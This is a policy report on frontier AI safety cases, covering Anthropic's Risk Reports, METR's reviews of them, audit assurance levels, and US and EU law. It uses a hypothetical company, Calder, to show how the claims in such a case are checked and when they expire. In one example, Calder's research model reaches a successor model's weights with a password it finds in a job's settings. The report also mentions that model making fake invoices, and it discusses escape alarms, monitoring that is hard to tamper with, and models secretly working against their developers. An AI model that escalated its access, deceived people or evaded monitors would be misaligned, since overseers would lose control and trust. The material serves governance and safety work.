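Anthropic also said that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and a second incident on the same platforms supports this. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models for things other than their assigned work. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

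Disclosure was much slower. The filter gap ended in April, but the public had no corrected rating until August 14. Anthropic's policy requires prompt updates about some new models but not about a false statement in an earlier report. A company that discovers a serious defeater should mark the affected rating as provisional at once and publish the details when it is safe.

### What METR concluded

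METR has reviewed the series from the beginning. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and revised them during the review. METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR (March 2026) later found that the report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some of the analysis could be better.

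METR (2026) was more critical in its next review, in May, which concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. In an updated review, METR explained that most of the relevant tests could not settle whether this was true because the model already did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

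An employee may know better than any test whether a model can replace a colleague. But 16 people is a small sample, and they all work for the company that wants to keep developing the model. METR criticized Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic could have been right about the risk without adequately supporting its conclusion.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident the same methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's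 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds. An argument based on a model's limited ability expires when the model improves, and Anthropic's models improve every few months. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, it could use the same reasoning to give the same rating in a future report, when that rating is no longer correct.

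Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion, finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

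METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Outsiders can therefore see that METR and Anthropic disagree about the threshold, but they can't judge who is right.

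Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft of the August misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the section candid but made three criticisms: one part was more reassuring than the record supported, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and Anthropic had fully redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. They are useful because a person can check them against the records. The model's praise is much less useful, since a model with strong covert abilities might write the same thing.

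### Compared with an organizational case

The Risk Reports contain several parts of an organizational case, but they leave out others:

| Part of an organizational case | Risk Reports |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Ratings in words for each threat, and an overall assessment of risks and benefits, but no numerical limit |
| Harms | A few types of catastrophe. The August report does not treat cyberattacks as a main threat |
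| Inventory | Public models and the riskiest internal ones, with no demonstration that every surface is included |
| Security | Protection of model weights, as one of the safeguards |
| Computing hardware | The policy does not require an account of how much Anthropic has or how it uses it |
| Governance | A review of certain past decisions, but no required assessment of safety culture |
| Incidents | Detailed accounts of several failures, with at least one removed from the public version |

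Anthropic says it also takes other risks seriously and deals with them through its usage rules and research. Concentrating on the worst outcomes keeps the reports manageable and may keep them from being shallow. But cyberattacks are a surprising omission in a year when AI models broke into real companies. The August report rates only the threats Anthropic chose, so readers can't learn from it how much danger the company's activities create as a whole.

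Anthropic's leaders mostly control the outcome, because the board and the trust normally hear about their decision only afterward. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review, but it had not used that power for the August report.

Anthropic also decides whether its models have crossed the threshold that can make outside review compulsory. METR's disagreement about that threshold has no automatic effect, even if it is well founded.

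Anthropic can change the thresholds too. In May, it replaced its test for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" certain attackers, and the new one is whether it can substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new test. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady AI progress would not meet its research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

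Anthropic's reasons for both changes are plausible. It wanted the weapons threshold to match the danger it has in mind, and the research threshold to identify the start of runaway progress. It also publishes old versions of the policy and a list of changes. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it should report the result under the old wording too, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from the models or from the new wording.

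## Who checks the case, and when it expires

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports, and its leaders approve them before telling the board. Calder could handle its organizational case the same way. It could also pay an outside auditor to write the case, or write it internally and have a separate team try to prove it wrong.

### Three possible authors

| Author | What they can see | What they have reason to overlook |
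|---|---|---|
| Calder's safety staff alone | Unreleased models, everyday workarounds, the arguments behind past decisions | Findings that would delay a release or expose their own mistakes |
| An outside auditor | Whatever Calder shares, and how other companies do the same things | Findings that could cost the auditor its next contract |
| Calder's staff, with separate challengers | Everything the staff see, plus flaws the authors missed | Assumptions that everyone at Calder shares |

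An outside auditor who wrote the case would have to learn most of it from Calder's staff, and would then be a poor judge of the result. The auditor's main advantage is having seen other companies. If three other clients store their monitoring records where engineers can't edit them, the auditor will notice that Calder doesn't.

Calder should therefore write the case itself and appoint challengers. Appointing them is not enough, as the Nimrod showed, so they should also report to the board, choose what to examine, and be able to add a defeater to the case without its writers' consent. Calder should not pay them for each defeater, because that would encourage trivial ones.

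The challengers also need a way to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Calder could extend its rule about unresolved objections to cover those the challengers raise, so that a release waits until the board decides.

The challengers would still work for Calder, and some might own shares in it, so an outside auditor should check the finished case along with a list of the challenges its writers rejected. If the auditor finds a serious defeater on that list, the challengers found a real problem and the writers were wrong to reject it.

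### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies adopt internal audit, which large companies in other industries already have. Internal auditors are employees who examine the company's governance, risk management and controls on the board's behalf and report directly to it. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine in the coming months, and the board approves the plan.

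Internal auditors could look at three levels of an AI company:

| Level | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behavior? | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do access controls and logs work in daily use? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Can anyone override a release check? | Slowly | Low |

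Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they don't protect the weights from theft. They also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company that audited its models once a year would release about three major models between audits.

A company can hire its own auditors, outsource the work, or combine an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. The combination suits Calder because employees could handle the most sensitive material while outsiders test the biology filters. Full outsourcing would look more independent but give more outsiders access to secrets.

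Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. That objection is fair if the reader is a regulator or a customer. But Calder's board hears about the company mostly from managers who want to release products, and an internal auditor would give it another source.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues divide them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

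| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Well-hidden abilities; undisclosed models; practice that differs from policy | Feasible in January 2026 |
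| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, decision records, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
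| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them at AAL-1, and mostly on evidence they gather themselves at AAL-2. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, check most or all of its safety cases, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think agreements between rival governments, such as the United States and China, might eventually need AAL-4.

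An AAL-2 audit could catch careless mistakes by Calder but probably not deliberate deception. For example, 600,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for in Calder's logs. AAL-2 auditors would see the computing records and could ask about the gap, but they would assume that Calder was not deceiving them. Ruling out a secret training run would take an AAL-3 audit, or AAL-4 if the run was small. The rest of the case relies on the claim that Calder's inventory is complete, so it depends on a kind of audit that nobody could perform when the scale was published.

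The forecast for AAL-2, which depended on investment in protecting confidential information and standardizing methods, looks optimistic. As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit. This is only weak evidence, because a company might keep an audit private, and the methods could be ready before anyone completes an audit with them.

The closest public examples of outside review cover only part of a company. METR had wide access at Anthropic, but only to study automated research, and Transluce planned to spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests. Other outsiders get much less access. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI said that researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had limited information and only a few days, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

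The forecast date for AAL-3 has not arrived, but the forecast assumed that large investments would begin soon. A company can also hardly move to multiyear audits before anyone has established shorter ones. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says his think tank plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the industry's auditor, so other organizations would have to do most of the auditing. METR plans to assess AI companies themselves as well as their individual models.

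### How a conclusion expires

To guard against configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lose its status automatically when one of them fails. They suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would monitor settings that can change at any time.

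An entry in Calder's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the research model cannot leave its environment without setting off an alarm.
- **Valid while:** the model, its tools and its permissions match the ones Calder tested; the monitors receive a complete log; nobody has reported an escape.
- **Who checks:** software compares the settings every day, and the monitoring team inspects the log every week.
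- **If a condition fails:** the claim becomes provisional at once, and unsupported if nobody completes a review within 14 days.
- **Final date:** June 30, 2027, even if every condition still holds.

Without the 14-day rule, a busy company could leave a claim "under review" for a year. The final date covers changes that Calder hasn't thought to watch for.

Some conditions can fail even if Calder changes nothing. If someone outside the company retrains the small published model and it then passes the easier biology tasks, Calder can no longer support its claim that the model is too weak to help. A new way to get past filters, or a finding like AISI's that recent models are harder to monitor, should also trigger a review.

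### A new permission at Calder

In April 2027, Calder's researchers ask to let the research model start its own training jobs on the rented servers. Until now a person has had to start each one. Calder looks up every condition in its case that mentions the model's permissions or the rented servers. A company that reviewed its case only for new models would miss this change, because the model's weights are the same.

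| Condition | After the change | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors receive a log of everything the research model does | False: the rented servers keep separate logs | The claim about escapes loses its support |
| Staff face at most 50 alarms a day | False: a trial added 15 a day to the usual 40 | Calder can't guarantee a response within 24 hours |
| The research model cannot reach the successor's weights | Unknown: nobody has tested this from inside a training job | The claim about theft becomes provisional |
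| The flagship's filters match the tested version | True | None |

The flagship is unchanged, but its alarms go to the same reviewers. Any claim that depends on those reviewers responding to misuse of the flagship within 24 hours is now in doubt too. Calder would have missed this by reviewing only the research model.

Calder keeps the permission switched off while it works through the list. It sends the missing logs to the monitors and adds a reviewer. Then it tests whether the model can get at the successor's weights, and the model gets in with a password it finds in a job's settings. Calder gives each job its own restricted account and repeats the test. This time the model can't get at the weights, so Calder grants the permission with a new set of conditions.

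The more broadly Calder words its conditions, the more changes it has to review. Suppose it makes 60 changes a month, and reviewing one takes three working days. If a tenth of the changes touch a condition, the reviews take 18 working days, slightly less than one employee works in a month. If half of them do, the reviews take 90 days and need more than four employees, who would be tempted to approve changes without checking them. If the conditions are too narrow, a claim still counts as valid after the facts behind it have changed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new assessment.

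### What the law requires

No law yet requires an organizational case, but several laws compel parts of one.

The European Union's AI Act imposes mandatory duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable models. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which is voluntary, according to an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A company that signs the code commits to a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable and to a report on each model. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not to the systems built around them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years.

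The code also requires signatories to decide who is responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues suggest internal audit as a way to do the checking.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan,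 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

In the United States, the main duties come from three similar state laws. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 word for word. New York has opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

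Illinois passed the third law in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but its most unusual requirement, a yearly independent audit, starts a year later. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), all three states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can fine it up to $3 million for later ones.

| Part of an organizational case | What these laws and the code compel | What they leave out |
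|---|---|---|
| Top claim | EU: a judgment that risks from the company's models are acceptable. States: thresholds for dangerous abilities | A numerical limit on the company's total risk |
| Inventory | States: a public report on each new or substantially changed frontier model at release | A list of every surface |
| Internal deployment | States: a confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The full assessments |
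| Security | EU: a commitment to protect models. States: a public description of how the company protects unreleased weights | Public evidence that the protection works |
| Governance | EU: clear responsibility for risk. States: a description of internal governance | An independent measure of safety culture |
| Incidents | California: a report within 15 days. New York: within 72 hours | Many thefts and near misses |
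| Outside review | Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028 | A check that the company's framework is good enough |
| Computing hardware | Nothing comparable | A full account of how the company uses it |

Incident reporting has a surprisingly large gap. California and New York treat stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If someone copied the pharma variant from the drug company's data center, Calder would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt. The research model's fake invoices apparently would not count as a critical safety incident either.

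Contractor platforms are easy to miss too. The state laws require a public report when a company deploys a model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic's contractors had that kind of access when the biological filters were off.

The laws set a stricter baseline than some companies do. They exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

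Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework and will assess its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted report, but the law does not explicitly give state officials the right to see the full report.

California and New York also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage companies from exaggerating. But a precise claim is easier to disprove than a vague one, so a company's lawyers may prefer "we take strong precautions" to a statement about how long it would take to copy the weights.

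A company that complied with every rule in the table would have many of the documents for an organizational case but not the case itself, because no law requires it to argue from them to a conclusion about the whole company. It could reuse the same material in making that argument. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the European code and SB 53, and includes sections on outside assessors, updated model reports and risk culture.

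### Regulating companies or models

Under most of these laws, the first test is whether a company has trained a large enough model. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who both contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, argued for regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models.

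A good reason to apply rules to the company rather than its models is that many of the risks are in the company. Calder will replace its flagship model within months, but the same managers will approve its successor, and the same security team will guard it. A rule about models also leads to arguments over which version counts. A small model trained to imitate the flagship might be dangerous in one field and still fall below the computing threshold.

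But revenue is a poor way to choose the companies. A startup could spend $3 billion on a powerful model for internal research, sell nothing, and avoid the heaviest duties in both states. The RAISE Act 2.0, a New York bill introduced in October 2026, would close this gap. According to StateScoop, it would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. They would have to report quarterly how much of their AI research is automated, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices.

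Spending is an imperfect guide too. A company that spends little might build something dangerous by copying the methods of one that spends more, and a thief who steals model weights spends nothing on development. Large companies might also split their work among partners to stay under the limit. California and New York count the revenue of companies under common control, but this doesn't cover independent contractors.

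Company-wide duties are also harder to enforce. An inspector can test whether a model answers a forbidden question, but people can disagree about what counts as "adequate governance." AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The two approaches work better together. Spending could determine which companies must produce an organizational case, and a company that spends less could also have to produce one if any of its models had a dangerous ability. The case would still need tests of particular models.

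### Cost, independence and leaks

The audit fee should be affordable for the companies that matter most. For a developer that spends $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.3% of annual spending, and a $5 million AAL-3 engagement would cost 1.5%. Staff time could be a bigger expense, since the people who can explain a monitor to an auditor are often the people who maintain it. For a small company, the same audit could use up most of the safety budget, which is a good reason to match the depth of the audit to the risk.

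Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. A company that pays its auditor can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. Rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income as too much from one client. If a firm audited only frontier AI companies and all paid the same fee, it would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 for 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, and they would have to share one auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other work.

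They also want AI companies to stop paying their auditors directly, and have called for progress by the end of 2026. One option is for every company to pay into a fund and a public body to assign the auditors. Calder would then have no contract to withhold after a bad report. The public body would need protection from political pressure.

An auditor with access to secrets is another possible source of leaks. Calder can make auditors work on its premises with monitored computers, and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. The security branch of its case should list the auditors among the insiders who might steal a model. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its models to pass. Anthropic and AISI have tested software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in regular use.

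### When paperwork replaces safety work

The worry about a "paperwork culture" applies to Calder too, because the few people who understand its monitors would have to both describe and improve them.

Calder can reduce the burden by updating the case automatically from records it already keeps, such as the daily comparison of settings. It can also keep a list of changes made because of the case, such as any fixes for the exposed password and the shortage of reviewers that the review found in the example above. If a year of work on the case leads to no repairs, canceled releases or new tests, Calder should suspect that the case has become paperwork and cut it back.

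### If progress is fast

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk doubt that companies will produce convincing high-assurance safety cases in time. Such a case would show that even a very powerful AI system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If systems that powerful arrive within a few years, a company would probably need security that could stop attacks by the most capable governments, and nobody has publicly shown that an AI company has it.

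The company would also have to show that its model isn't secretly working against it. Suppose Calder's best tests bring the chance of this down to 2%, which would be an impressive result. To stay within its limit of 3 in 100,000 for unintended behavior, Calder would have to keep the chance that such a model causes a catastrophe despite the safeguards below 0.15%. Earlier AI systems might speed up the necessary research, but the most helpful ones would arrive only shortly before the dangerous ones, and Calder would need reasons to trust their work too.

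A company that could not make the case would then have to stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors continued. Its leaders might refuse for commercial reasons, or because they sincerely believe that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence others. On this view, a bad test result would not change what the company does, so tests that matter only if the result is reassuring are a poor use of researchers' time.

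This is a strong argument against expecting organizational cases to stop dangerous development by themselves, but a weaker one against writing them. A board can learn from a failed case which safeguard to improve first, and governments can use it as evidence of danger that they could not easily get elsewhere. The argument also suggests that companies should put effort into tests that could reveal a serious problem, or show which of two safeguards works better, before polishing the argument for a conclusion they have already reached.

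Governments could also reduce competitive pressure by applying the same limit to every company. The European Commission can already restrict access to a model, and the RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. Officials would still need evidence to justify a restriction, and they could start by looking for it in the claims a company has failed to support.
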